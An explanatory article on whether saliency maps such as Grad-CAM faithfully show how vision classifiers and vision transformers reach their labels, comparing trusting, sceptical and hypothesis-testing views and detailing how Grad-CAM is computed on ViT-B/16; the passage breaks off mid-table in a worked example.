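# Whether saliency maps of vision models show understanding or faithful reasoning

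## Saliency maps, vision transformers and the questions asked of them

A saliency map is a heatmap that shows which regions of an image mattered to one output of a vision model. Researchers and engineers compute them for image classifiers, medical imaging systems and other neural networks too complicated to read directly. The usual display is a photograph, the model's label for it, and a copy with warm colours over the highest-scoring regions.

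Suppose the photograph shows a Siberian husky, the label is "Siberian husky" and the warm colours cover the dog. A viewer might conclude that the model's answer depended on the dog's pixels, and might also make the much larger claim that the model recognised the dog by the features that make it a husky. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows two essentially identical maps for a single husky photograph, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". Warm colours on the dog therefore cannot, by themselves, explain why the model answered "Siberian husky" rather than "transverse flute".

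People who read saliency maps tend to confuse three questions: whether the map is faithful to the model, whether it looks right to a person, and whether the model relies on the properties that make the label correct. The answer to any one of these can be yes while the answer to the other two is no.

### What a saliency map is a map of

A saliency map gives a score to each pixel or region of an image, and those scores depend on the model, the image and the chosen output of the model. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) define the problem as ranking an image's pixels by their influence on the network's score for a given class. A different class can produce a different map for the same model and image. *RISE* (2018), which introduces a mapping method of that name, shows separate maps for "bird" and "person" from one photograph and one network. The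 phrase "the model's saliency map for this picture" is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't specify which output the map concerns.

How well a saliency map locates an object can also depend on the method used to make the map. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, ran 13 methods on one vision transformer over the same 1,000 photographs and checked how often the brightest point of the map fell inside a box around the object. The rate ranged from 49% to 93% across methods.

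Many methods start from a gradient. A classifier computes a score for every class and chooses the label with the largest score. The gradient of a class score with respect to the image gives the rate at which that score would change if each pixel value rose slightly. To show why this might measure importance, Simonyan and colleagues begin with a linear model, S(I) = w·I + b, where I is the image as a list of pixel values, w holds a weight for each value and b is a constant. In this model, a pixel's importance is the size of its weight. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the w of that function is the gradient at that image. Their map takes the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel and, for a colour image, keeps the largest value across the three colour channels.

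The gradient describes the effect of small changes to the image, so it may not predict what happens when a whole region is removed. The choice of output also matters, because most classifiers pass their scores through a softmax, a function that turns them into probabilities summing to one. The probability of "husky" can then rise merely because the score for "wolf" falls. Simonyan and colleagues used raw scores for this reason when they generated images typical of a class.

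Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman expected the pixels with large gradients to coincide with the object, and they used their saliency maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network was trained only on image labels. This was an early case of judging a saliency map by whether it highlights the object.

### How a vision transformer turns patches into a label

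A vision transformer (ViT) is an image model that cuts a picture into patches and moves information between them through a mechanism called attention. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced it in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), applying an architecture from language processing to images with as few changes as possible. A common reference model is ViT-B/16, where "B" means the Base size and 16 is the width of a patch in pixels.

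ViT-B/16 cuts a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch is 16 by 16 pixels with three colour channels, so it holds 768 numbers. A learned linear step converts these into a new list of 768 numbers, and the model adds a learned code for the patch's position. The result is a patch token, which represents that patch inside the model. The model then puts a class token at the front of the sequence to gather information from the patches. This token starts out the same for every image and corresponds to no region. The resulting 197 tokens enter the first of 12 layers.

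Each layer begins with attention, which 12 "heads" compute in parallel. Within a head, every token yields a query, a key and a value, each a list of 64 numbers. The head multiplies one token's query by another's key, entry by entry, sums the products and divides the sum by the square root of 64. It does this for all 197 keys and passes the results through a softmax, which gives 197 attention weights that sum to one. The token then receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. The layer combines the outputs of its heads, and then a small two-layer network processes each token separately.

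The layer adds the result of each step to what the token already held, which is called a residual connection, so a token can keep its earlier content even where attention adds little. After the twelfth layer, a final linear step computes the class scores from the class token's 768 numbers alone. There are 1,000 scores for the standard version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

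A heatmap built from patch tokens has only 196 cells, each covering 256 pixels, and the smooth blobs in published figures come from enlarging that grid. Attention can also bring content from anywhere in the image into a patch's token, so the token no longer describes only that patch. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found heads in the lowest layers that already attended to most of the image. A high score in a late layer therefore marks where a token started, but some of the token's content may have come from elsewhere.

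The class token's attention weights assign a number to every patch, so they can be displayed as a heatmap. Each image has 144 sets of these weights, one per head per layer, so producing a single map requires choosing how to combine them. Dosovitskiy and colleagues displayed attention maps and concluded that the model attends to regions that are "semantically relevant for classification".

### Faithfulness, plausibility and human agreement

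That conclusion comes from comparing the maps with a person's idea of which regions are relevant, which does not show whether the maps also describe the model correctly. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper is about language systems, but the distinction is not specific to text. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an interpretation can be plausible regardless of whether the model was correct or the interpretation faithful.

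Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are convincing but misleading. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They conclude that a test of faithfulness must not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. People who could tell by inspection that an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human annotations of the "right" regions are also unsuitable for testing faithfulness, because they record what a model ought to use rather than what it does use. A faithful map may well look wrong when the model makes a mistake.

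In one study of plausibility, clinicians reviewed 100 chest X-ray heatmaps for *PulmoX-Net*, a classifier of lung and chest conditions. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, a method that weights a layer's features by the gradient of the class score. The clinicians gave them a mean plausibility of 4.39 out of 5, and in 95% of cases the highlighted area matched the expected abnormality fully or in part. These ratings are useful for designing a display that clinicians will accept, but they are weak evidence about the network. The review covered only images that the network had classified correctly, and clinicians would rate a heatmap the same way even if the class score depended on something other than the highlighted area.

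Human agreement is narrower than plausibility. It measures how similar a saliency map is to a human reference map, which records the regions that people look at, click on or mark as important. It can be calculated without anyone judging whether the saliency map is convincing, but it still uses human responses as the standard.

Faithfulness has no equally direct measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that still uses the 2020 definition, notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on proxies. These proxies rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary from one task or model to another. Jacovi and Goldberg also think all-or-nothing verdicts are unproductive. Any explanation simplifies, so it will misrepresent the model on some inputs. "Faithful" and "unfaithful" are therefore shorthand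 for the two ends of a scale, and the practical question is how faithful a map is for a given model, task or kind of input.

### What "reasoning" and "understanding" can mean for a classifier

The definition of faithfulness depends on the phrase "reasoning process", and Jacovi and Goldberg themselves ask what that is. ViT-B/16 turns pixels into scores in a single pass through 12 layers, without writing out any steps, so its reasoning can only be the computation in that pass. We can study this computation at a coarse level, by asking which parts of the image the score depends on, or study its mechanism, by asking which features the layers compute and how later layers combine them.

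A heatmap assigns one number to each location. That number can indicate how much the output depends on the location, but not the mechanism, such as whether the texture or the outline there mattered, or whether the location mattered only in combination with another. A heatmap's faithfulness is therefore how accurately it shows what the output depends on. Even this requires assuming that different parts of the input contribute independently of one another, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg identify but do not endorse.

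"Understanding" also needs a workable definition. For image classifiers, it can mean relying on the properties that make an answer correct, so that changing irrelevant properties does not change the answer. The opposite is relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not make it correct.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated the difference by training a network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but it fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned location instead of shape. Rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would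 all work on images with the original arrangement. Only images that break this pattern can distinguish between the rules, so high accuracy on familiar data cannot establish understanding in the working sense. People also have to decide which rule they intended, because the training images are consistent with all three.

Philosophers and AI researchers still disagree about what "understanding" means. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022) cites a survey that asked 480 language researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense; 51% said it could and 49% said it could not. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, also about language models, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) describe one camp that applies the word freely, another that permits only statistical description and a third that thinks the question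 idle, and they reject all three. The rival accounts of understanding they list include a grasp of causes, a grasp of how facts connect, and continued success when a problem is varied but its structure is preserved. The last is closest to the working sense. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, requires an internal model that tracks real regularities in its target and supports reliable prediction, and treats understanding as a matter of degree.

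The working sense of "understanding" requires less than some of these accounts do, but an experiment can test it by changing a property of the image and checking whether the answer holds. Someone who thinks understanding requires more can accept the result and call it robustness.

### Four cases behind one heatmap

A saliency map can be faithful or unfaithful. The model can be sound, meaning it relies on the properties that make the label correct, or it can depend on a shortcut. Together, these distinctions give four cases.

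If the star-and-moon network had learned shape, it would be a sound model. Its score for "star" would depend on the star's points and edges, and a faithful map would mark them.

The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained used a shortcut, because its score depended on where the white pixels lay. Those pixels belonged to the star, so a faithful map could mark the same star. The same problem can arise with photographs. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) collected pictures of graffiti, with no freight car in them, that four ImageNet classifiers all labelled "freight car". Where the graffiti is on the side of a wagon, a faithful map for "freight car" would put its heat on the wagon, though this is an inference from where the paint is, not a measurement. Vision transformers also rely on such shortcuts to a degree. Over 100 classes, Neuhaus and colleagues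 scored how well a model's confidence separated real examples from pictures showing only the shortcut, with 1 as a perfect result. A ViT-B trained on ImageNet alone scored 0.850, and one pretrained on a larger collection scored 0.917.

In medical images, the shortcut can lie within the correct region too. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* describes maps that highlighted the lower lungs and heart margins, as well as monitor wiring and breathing tubes, which may have been shortcuts.

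*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence of unfaithful maps. Adebayo and colleagues planted an artificial shortcut in the training images of one class. They counted a network as reliant on the shortcut if adding it to images the network had placed in other classes moved more than 85% of them into that class. The gradient-based maps they tested were less effective at revealing the shortcut when it was a blurred background than when it was a visible tag or stripe. If such a map highlights the foreground object while the score depends on the blur behind it, the map looks reasonable but doesn't show the shortcut the model is using.

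Adebayo and colleagues also trained normal networks, for which adding the shortcut had that effect less than 10% of the time. The maps were prone to false alarms for these networks and could indicate that a network depended on a planted signal it did not use. The networks were convolutional, an older design that passes small filters across the image, so the result may not apply exactly to vision transformers.

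A false alarm of this kind draws heat away from the object, but an unfaithful map of a sound model can also land on the object by luck. The objects in the photographs that Nishankar and colleagues used were large and mostly central, and a point placed at random fell inside the object's box about 60% of the time. For Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16, the figure was 93%. On a stricter measure, 56% of Grad-CAM's heat lay within the object's exact outline, against 18% for a random map. Grad-CAM does find objects, but these results don't show whether the model's score depended on what the map marked.

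A photograph of a freight car can illustrate all four cases. The car is in the middle of the frame and has graffiti on its side. The label is "freight car", and the saliency map highlights the side of the car.

| | Sound model | Shortcut-using model |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful map** | The score depends on the wagon's doors and frame, and the heat marks them. | The score depends on the graffiti, and the heat marks it. |
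| **Unfaithful map** | The score depends on the wheels and couplings. The heat sits mid-frame whatever the model computes. | The score depends on the rails and gravel around the wagon. The heat sits mid-frame whatever the model computes. |

The viewer sees the same picture, label and colours in every cell. To find out whether a map is faithful, an experimenter has to alter the model or the highlighted regions and check whether the map and the score change as they should. The experimenter needs different photographs, such as ones of unpainted wagons and painted walls, to find out whether the model is sound or uses a shortcut.

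## Three views of what the maps show

Researchers disagree about how much a viewer may conclude from a heatmap before anyone has tested it. On what can be called the trusting view, a map shows what the model used, so a map that matches human judgement is a reason to trust the model. On the sceptical view, a map is a persuasive picture that does not explain the answer. On the hypothesis view, a map is a guess about which regions the output depends on, usable once someone has tested that method on that model. Few researchers hold a pure version of any of these views. For example, the original Grad-CAM paper is the main source for the trusting view, but it also includes a faithfulness check.

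### Maps as a reason to trust the model

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) begin *Grad-CAM* with the problem that deep networks fail without warning or explanation. They think the purpose of explanations should change as AI improves. While a system is much weaker than people, explanations should help researchers find its failures. Once it is about as good as people, explanations should help users trust it to the right degree. For Selvaraju and colleagues, a good visual explanation picks out the object that the label names, not its neighbours, and shows fine detail.

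Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, so the human studies used a variant called Guided Grad-CAM. It multiplies the Grad-CAM heatmap, pixel by pixel, by a sharper map from guided backpropagation, a gradient method that passes only positive signals back through the network. For the label "tiger cat", the resulting map shows the cat's stripes, ears and eyes.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether people could tell which class a saliency map was for. They chose photographs containing exactly two labelled categories and made maps for 90 image-category pairs, using two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet. They then asked 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, which of the two categories each map depicted. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing would give about 50%,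 so Grad-CAM added information about the class that guided backpropagation alone lacked, though workers still got almost four in ten answers wrong.

Another study tested whether maps could help people choose the more reliable of two models. VGG-16 was more accurate than AlexNet, scoring 79.09 against 69.20 on a standard measure. The researchers used only images that both networks had labelled correctly, so workers could not use the labels to tell which network was better. They showed 54 workers a map from each network and asked which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to +2. With Guided Grad-CAM, VGG-16 scored an average of 1.27, between "slightly more reliable" and "clearly more reliable".

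This is direct evidence that maps can carry information about a model's quality that its answers do not. However, VGG-16 also scored 1.00 with guided backpropagation, so Grad-CAM accounted for only a small part of the preference. The study compared only one pair of networks, so it can't show how often the network with the more convincing map is the better one.

In the paper's example of gender bias, Selvaraju and colleagues inspected the maps themselves rather than recruiting participants. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 pictures for each from an image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy at test time. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hair, and the network labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The researchers found that 78% of the doctors in the training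 pictures were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the size of each class the same. The retrained network reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set, and in the examples they show, the maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves instead.

This is probably the strongest evidence for the trusting view, because looking at a map led to a better model. But the map's highlighting of a face only suggested that gender mattered. The count of training pictures and the pattern of errors supported this, and rebalancing the pictures might have helped even if nobody had looked at a map.

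As well as using human judgement, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of each image, recorded how the score changed, and compared the result with each method's map. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, where 1 would mean an identical ordering of regions and 0 no relation. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the existing methods. Its correlation was higher than those of the alternatives they tried, but still weak.

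Medical researchers have since used Grad-CAM to explain individual mistakes. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, Barekatain and Glocker (2025) examined two errors by DINO, a vision transformer trained first on unlabelled images and then on a particular task. In one, the model labelled a monocyte, a type of white blood cell, as an immature granulocyte with 67.43% confidence. The heatmap was strongest around the nucleus, and they suggest that the model mistook the nucleus's shape and granularity for those of an immature granulocyte. In the other, the model labelled a benign breast lesion as malignant with 79.17% confidence. The heatmap covered the centre of the lesion, and they take this to mean that the model focused on features of malignancy such as asymmetry or irregular margins. They conclude that Grad-CAM can reveal why a model misclassifies images.

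The maps support only part of this interpretation. They highlight the nucleus and the lesion, but the references to granularity and irregular margins come from the researchers' knowledge of what distinguishes the classes. A model that correctly classified the lesion as benign would presumably depend on the same area.

Barekatain and Glocker also want hospitals to consider the quality of explanations when choosing a model. DINO had the best Grad-CAM results in their tests, but it was right on 80.77% of the ultrasound images, compared with 89.74% for Swin, another type of transformer. If DINO's maps do not show the reasons for its answers, a hospital that followed this advice could lose accuracy and gain very little.

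Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, go further and build human agreement into training. Their models write out their reasoning before answering written questions about images. People had drawn a box around the part of each training image needed to answer the question, and the training rewarded a model for the share of its map's heat that fell inside the box. This share was 19% in the original model, 25% after training without the map reward, and 30% after the full training. The map reward also improved the average result on nine question-answering benchmarks by 1.5%. Gong and colleagues report that models tended to answer correctly when the heat fell in the right place.

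The share of heat inside the box measures how well the map agrees with human judgment, although they describe a high share as a sign of faithful reasoning. The gain in accuracy is good evidence that the boxes were useful for training, but weaker evidence that the maps show how the trained model reaches its answers, because training on a map could change the map more than it changes what the answer depends on.

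### Maps as persuasive pictures

Rudin argues against explaining complicated models because an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong for some inputs. If the explanation is right for 90% of inputs, a user who can't tell which inputs make up the other 10% can't rely on it in any particular case. Rudin argues that the user therefore can't trust the model either.

Rudin's more specific argument about saliency maps applies even if both the label and the map are correct. A map can help show which part of an image a classifier ignores, but not what the classifier does with the rest. Rudin says the husky and flute maps are nearly identical because saliency maps tend to highlight edges, and a photograph has the same edges whichever label the map is for.

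Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, so readers don't see the maps for incorrect labels. Rudin thinks this gives readers false confidence in the method and the model, since the maps for all the labels could be identical even if the model were always wrong.

The husky example is a single photograph, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. Mechanical Turk workers could sometimes tell which class a map was for, but their photographs contained two categories of object, usually in different places, so they could identify the class just from which object the map covered. By contrast, "husky" and "flute" are alternative labels for the same pixels, as are "benign" and "malignant" when there is one lesion. In these cases a method can locate objects well and still not explain the choice of label.

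Another result from Selvaraju and colleagues can support either side. They altered a photograph of a dog and a cat, too slightly for people to notice, so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and the animals almost none. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the dog and the cat. Selvaraju and colleagues present this as robustness to adversarial noise. A sceptic could reply that the maps looked right while the model's answer was wrong. The maps could still be faithful, because they show which parts of the image support a chosen label, even if the model gives a different answer. But someone who saw only these maps would not have known that the model was wrong.

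Rudin proposes using interpretable models, which are constrained so that people can follow how they reach an answer. Rudin believes that computer vision models can be made somewhat interpretable without losing accuracy, and suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, no one should be allowed to deploy a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well. But Rudin acknowledges that explanations of black boxes can expose faults. One network for chest X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of X-ray equipment. Rudin writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed this.

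Leavitt and Morcos (2020) suggest in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that saliency maps persuade people partly because gradient-based methods naturally emphasise edges, which also stand out to human viewers. The maps therefore tend to match people's expectations whether or not they reflect anything about the model. The paper cites randomisation tests in which many methods produced nearly the same map after researchers replaced the model's learned weights. Leavitt and Morcos also warn that a striking graphic can make people feel strongly that they understand, however accurate it is, and that researchers who inspect maps by eye can confirm their own biases.

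In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) criticise most papers on interpretability tools for relying on ad hoc evaluations instead of standard benchmarks. They favour tests that have a known right answer and resemble practical engineering tasks, such as finding a bug. They also doubt that saliency maps help much with such tasks, because a map only describes how a model handles an image the user already has, and the user could learn as much or more by directly studying how the model responds to such images.

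Casper and colleagues planted bugs called trojans in vision models so that they would know what a correct map should highlight. They added a small patch, such as a smiley face, to a few ImageNet photographs, changed the labels of those photographs, and trained the models on the altered dataset. The smiley face made one model classify images as "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. They then ran 16 attribution methods on images containing such patches and measured how closely each map matched the patch's position. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which marks outlines in an image without using the model.

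Most of the 16 methods did not clearly beat the edge detector. Five did somewhat better on average, but only a sixth method, occlusion, beat it consistently. Occlusion covers parts of the image and records the change in score. Guided Grad-CAM, the method from the Mechanical Turk studies, was one of the other ten.

These results count against the trusting view, because the networks had a strong dependence, known to the researchers, that most maps showed poorly. But the measure was strict. A map that marked only the smiley's mouth would score badly even if the network depended only on the mouth, and an engineer might still find that map useful. Casper and colleagues describe the benchmark as one source of evidence about a tool's usefulness, not a sufficient measure of it. Occlusion's success also counts against dismissing every saliency map.

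### Maps as hypotheses to test

If some methods find a planted patch and others do not, it makes more sense to test each method than to accept or reject them all. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reached a similar position in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* by studying networks that play Atari games. They recommend treating a saliency map as "an exploratory tool rather than an explanatory tool".

Atrey and colleagues first surveyed what other researchers had concluded from such maps. In 90 papers, they found 46 claims about the behaviour of game-playing networks that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the behaviour, but only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested. One claim was that a network had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and they could not see what observation would prove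 this false.

Atrey and colleagues then tested a well-known claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Good players open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can reach the top layers. A saliency map for one network strongly highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the network had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlighting should move with the tunnel. The researchers reflected the bricks from left to right, and in another version also reflected the ball and paddle. The highlighting did not follow the tunnel in either case.

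This result is evidence against the claim that the map showed a network aiming at tunnels. The network might never have learned to aim, or the map might have been unfaithful, and the result does not distinguish between the two. The networks also chose sequences of actions, which are harder to interpret than a single label. But the same method can be used on image classifiers. A researcher states what the map suggests, works out what else should be true if that is right, and changes the image to check.

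Leavitt and Morcos recommend much the same approach. They want researchers to use intuition as a source of hypotheses that an experiment could prove false. This requires saying in advance what result would count against each hypothesis.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, explain the need for this with an example from neuroscience. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain activity that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues argue that AI interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods, including saliency maps, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They suggest running each method on a randomised copy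 of the network as a minimum check. They call this "a very low bar" and want researchers also to compare each explanation with meaningful alternatives, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same observations.

Two studies from 2026 apply this thinking to particular models. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared seven methods on a vision transformer that classified breast MRI scans. In malignant cases, most of the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, but their results in deletion tests differed substantially. Grad-CAM was one of the two best in those tests, although in the malignant scan shown in the paper, its heat was more spread out than that of the other class-specific methods. A clinician choosing by appearance could easily have preferred a less faithful map. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that researchers should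 test maps quantitatively before anyone interprets them clinically, and that clinical plausibility can't replace such tests. They studied one task and a model that was right only 57% of the time, so their ranking of the methods may not hold for other tasks or models.

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, found that whether a map counts as faithful can also depend on the test. Using images of semiconductor wafer defects, they paired each of four networks with a suitable mapping method. When they deleted pixels by setting them to zero, attention rollout on a small vision transformer did better than Grad-CAM on the other three networks. When they blurred the pixels instead, the order reversed. They concluded that faithfulness is a joint property of the model, the explanation method and the way the image is altered. This complicates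 the hypothesis view, because a map can pass one reasonable test and fail another, so any claim that a map has been tested needs to name the test.

### The questions that divide the views

The three views disagree partly about whether a method defines a single map. Grad-CAM leaves several choices open, including which layer to use and what to do with negative values, though people who trust maps tend to speak of "the" Grad-CAM map for an image. Selvaraju and colleagues compared several options by how well the resulting maps located labelled objects. Discarding negative values, for example, cut the localisation error from 74.98% to 59.65%. This is a sensible way to build a tool for finding objects, but it means that some of the standard version's agreement with people comes from its designers' choices rather than from the networks it explains. If other reasonable settings give different maps,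 a reader needs some reason besides appearance to prefer one.

The three views also differ on whether maps track what the model computes. The trusting view depends on this being true in general. Sceptics expect many maps to stay much the same when the model changes. On the hypothesis view, how well maps track the computation should vary with the method and the model. Randomisation and deletion tests provide direct evidence on this.

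Human agreement is harder to settle by experiment because the views disagree about what it is evidence of. Gong and colleagues treat agreement as a sign of good reasoning. Leavitt and Morcos would expect some agreement from edges alone. On the hypothesis view, agreement cannot show that a map is faithful. But if other tests have already shown that it is, agreement is evidence that the model depends on regions people consider relevant.

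The views also differ on whether the location of the highlighted area reveals what the model recognised. Barekatain and Glocker inferred from a highlighted nucleus that the model had recognised its shape and granularity. Rudin denies that any map can support that inference, because location doesn't show how the model uses the information there. Someone who treats the map as a hypothesis can agree with Rudin and still use the location to choose what to change next. For example, an experimenter could smooth the grain of the nucleus while keeping its outline, then alter the outline while keeping the grain, and see which change affects the score for "immature granulocyte".

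## How Grad-CAM is computed on a vision transformer

Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, and applying it to vision transformers requires many more choices. The caption "Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16" could describe any of more than a hundred computations, and two of them can highlight different parts of the same photograph for the same class. Readers therefore need to know which computation produced a Grad-CAM map before they ask whether it is faithful.

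### The original formula

Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a feature map, also called a channel, which is a grid of numbers measuring how strongly the filter responded at each position.

Grad-CAM usually starts from the last convolutional layer. Deeper layers tend to respond to more meaningful features, such as parts of objects, but the fully connected layers that follow the convolutions in many networks lose information about position. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore expected the last convolutional layer to offer the best compromise between meaning and location.

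Suppose Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k at row i and column j, and y is the score for the chosen class, before the softmax. The first step gives each feature map a weight by averaging the gradient of y over all Z positions in the grid:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

A feature map gets a positive weight if slightly raising its values everywhere would raise the class score, and a negative weight if this would lower the score. The second step adds up the weighted feature maps at each position and replaces any negative total with zero:

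M(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative totals because those positions probably belong to other classes in the image. For VGG and AlexNet, M is a 14 by 14 grid of numbers. The last step enlarges M to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between grid points by smoothly blending neighbouring values.

For one type of convolutional network, this calculation divides up the class score exactly. The classifier in such a network averages each feature map over the grid, multiplies the average by a learned weight wₖ and adds up the results:

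y = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

Changing the order of the sums gives:

y = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)

The inner sum is now the contribution of one position, and the average of these contributions is the class score. An older method called class activation mapping, or CAM, displays the contributions as a heatmap. For such a network, Grad-CAM gives the same map, except that it scales the values by a constant and sets negative ones to zero, because the gradient recovers the learned weights. In other networks, later layers can combine positions in more complicated ways, and αₖ is only a linear approximation of what those layers do, so the values in the map need not add up to the score.

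### Six places to find features

A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps, so anyone who applies Grad-CAM to one must choose a substitute. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the options and reviews how other researchers handled the choice.

A common substitute for a convolutional feature map is the grid of patch tokens. In ViT-B/16, this grid is 14 by 14 with 768 channels, the same format as a convolutional layer's output. But the tokens change several times within each layer, so there are several versions of the grid to choose from.

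Each layer normalises every token twice, once before attention and once before the two-layer network. Normalising rescales the token's 768 numbers to a standard mean and spread, then applies learned adjustments. Wall and colleagues identify six points in a layer where a user could take the features for Grad-CAM.

| Location | What it holds | Size in ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Tokens after the first normalisation, before attention | 197 × 768 |
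| F2 | The attention weights of each head | 12 × 197 × 197 |
| F3 | The output of each head, before the layer combines them | 12 × 197 × 64 |
| F4 | Tokens after the second normalisation | 197 × 768 |
| F5 | The output of the two-layer network | 197 × 768 |
| F6 | The final output of the layer | 197 × 768 |

F2 differs from the others because attention weights describe links between tokens, not the content of a patch. A map from F2 shows where the class token drew information from, with more emphasis on the heads that mattered to the score. A map from F1 shows which patches carried features that favoured the class. Both maps are heatmaps on the same grid, and a viewer cannot tell from the picture which kind it is.

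F1 comes before attention in its own layer, but after the first layer it already includes information from other patches, because earlier layers have mixed it in. By the twelfth layer of ViT-B/16, every patch token has been through 11 rounds of attention. Wall and colleagues note that F1 does not yet include information from other patches, which is true only within a single layer. They acknowledge the earlier mixing when they discuss depth, and they expect later locations to give less precise maps, but they argue this from the architecture and do not measure it.

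The choice of layer therefore involves a trade-off. Features from an early layer are tied more closely to their own patches but are many steps from the class score, while features from a late layer are closer to the score but may contain content from anywhere in the image. Convolutional networks have a milder version of this problem. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM became much worse at distinguishing classes as they moved to shallower layers.

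### From a class score to a heatmap

Grad-CAM differentiates a single number, which for a classifier is usually the raw score for one class, often the predicted class. Differentiating the softmax probability instead makes the map also depend on the scores of competing classes. Wall and colleagues describe a segmentation method designed to do this with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description. The method's weights reflect the competition between the target description and the others.

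The next step is to remove the class token, which has no position in the grid. Some models have other tokens to remove. *CAM visualization*, a guide to the image-classification toolkit MMPretrain, mentions the distillation token in DeiT, a version of ViT that learns partly by imitating another network.

Although the class token does not appear in the map, it can still supply the weights. Wall and colleagues distinguish two ways of weighting the features. Suppose F(p, k) is feature k of token p. The patch-average weighting follows the original formula and averages the gradient over the 196 patch tokens:

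αₖ = (1/196) Σₚ ∂y/∂F(p, k)

The class-token weighting uses only the gradient at the class token:

αₖ = ∂y/∂F(class, k)

The patch average measures how the score would change if feature k rose slightly in every patch token, and the class-token gradient measures how it would change if the feature rose slightly in the class token instead. The two can have opposite signs because the model may use the same feature differently in the two kinds of token.

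With either weighting, the value for patch p is max(0, Σₖ αₖ F(p, k)). The user arranges the 196 values row by row in a 14 by 14 grid, in the order the model split the image into patches, and enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

F2 and F3 hold separate values for each head, so the user must also choose whether to add up the heads before or after dropping negative values. If one head gives a patch 3 and another gives it −2, adding first gives 1 and dropping negatives first gives 3.

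Finally, most users rescale the map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. This makes the colours easy to see but discards the map's overall strength. A map with values between 0 and 0.001 will look as vivid as one with values between 0 and 10, so readers can't tell from the colours in two figures which image contained stronger evidence for its label.

### A worked example

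The weights can matter a lot. Suppose a model cuts an image into four patches and represents each with two features. The gradient at the class token gives the weights (1, −0.5), while the average gradient over the patches gives (−0.2, 0.6).

| Patch | Features | Map with class-token weights | Map with patch-average weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Top right | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
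| Bottom left | (0, 2) | 0 | 1.2 |
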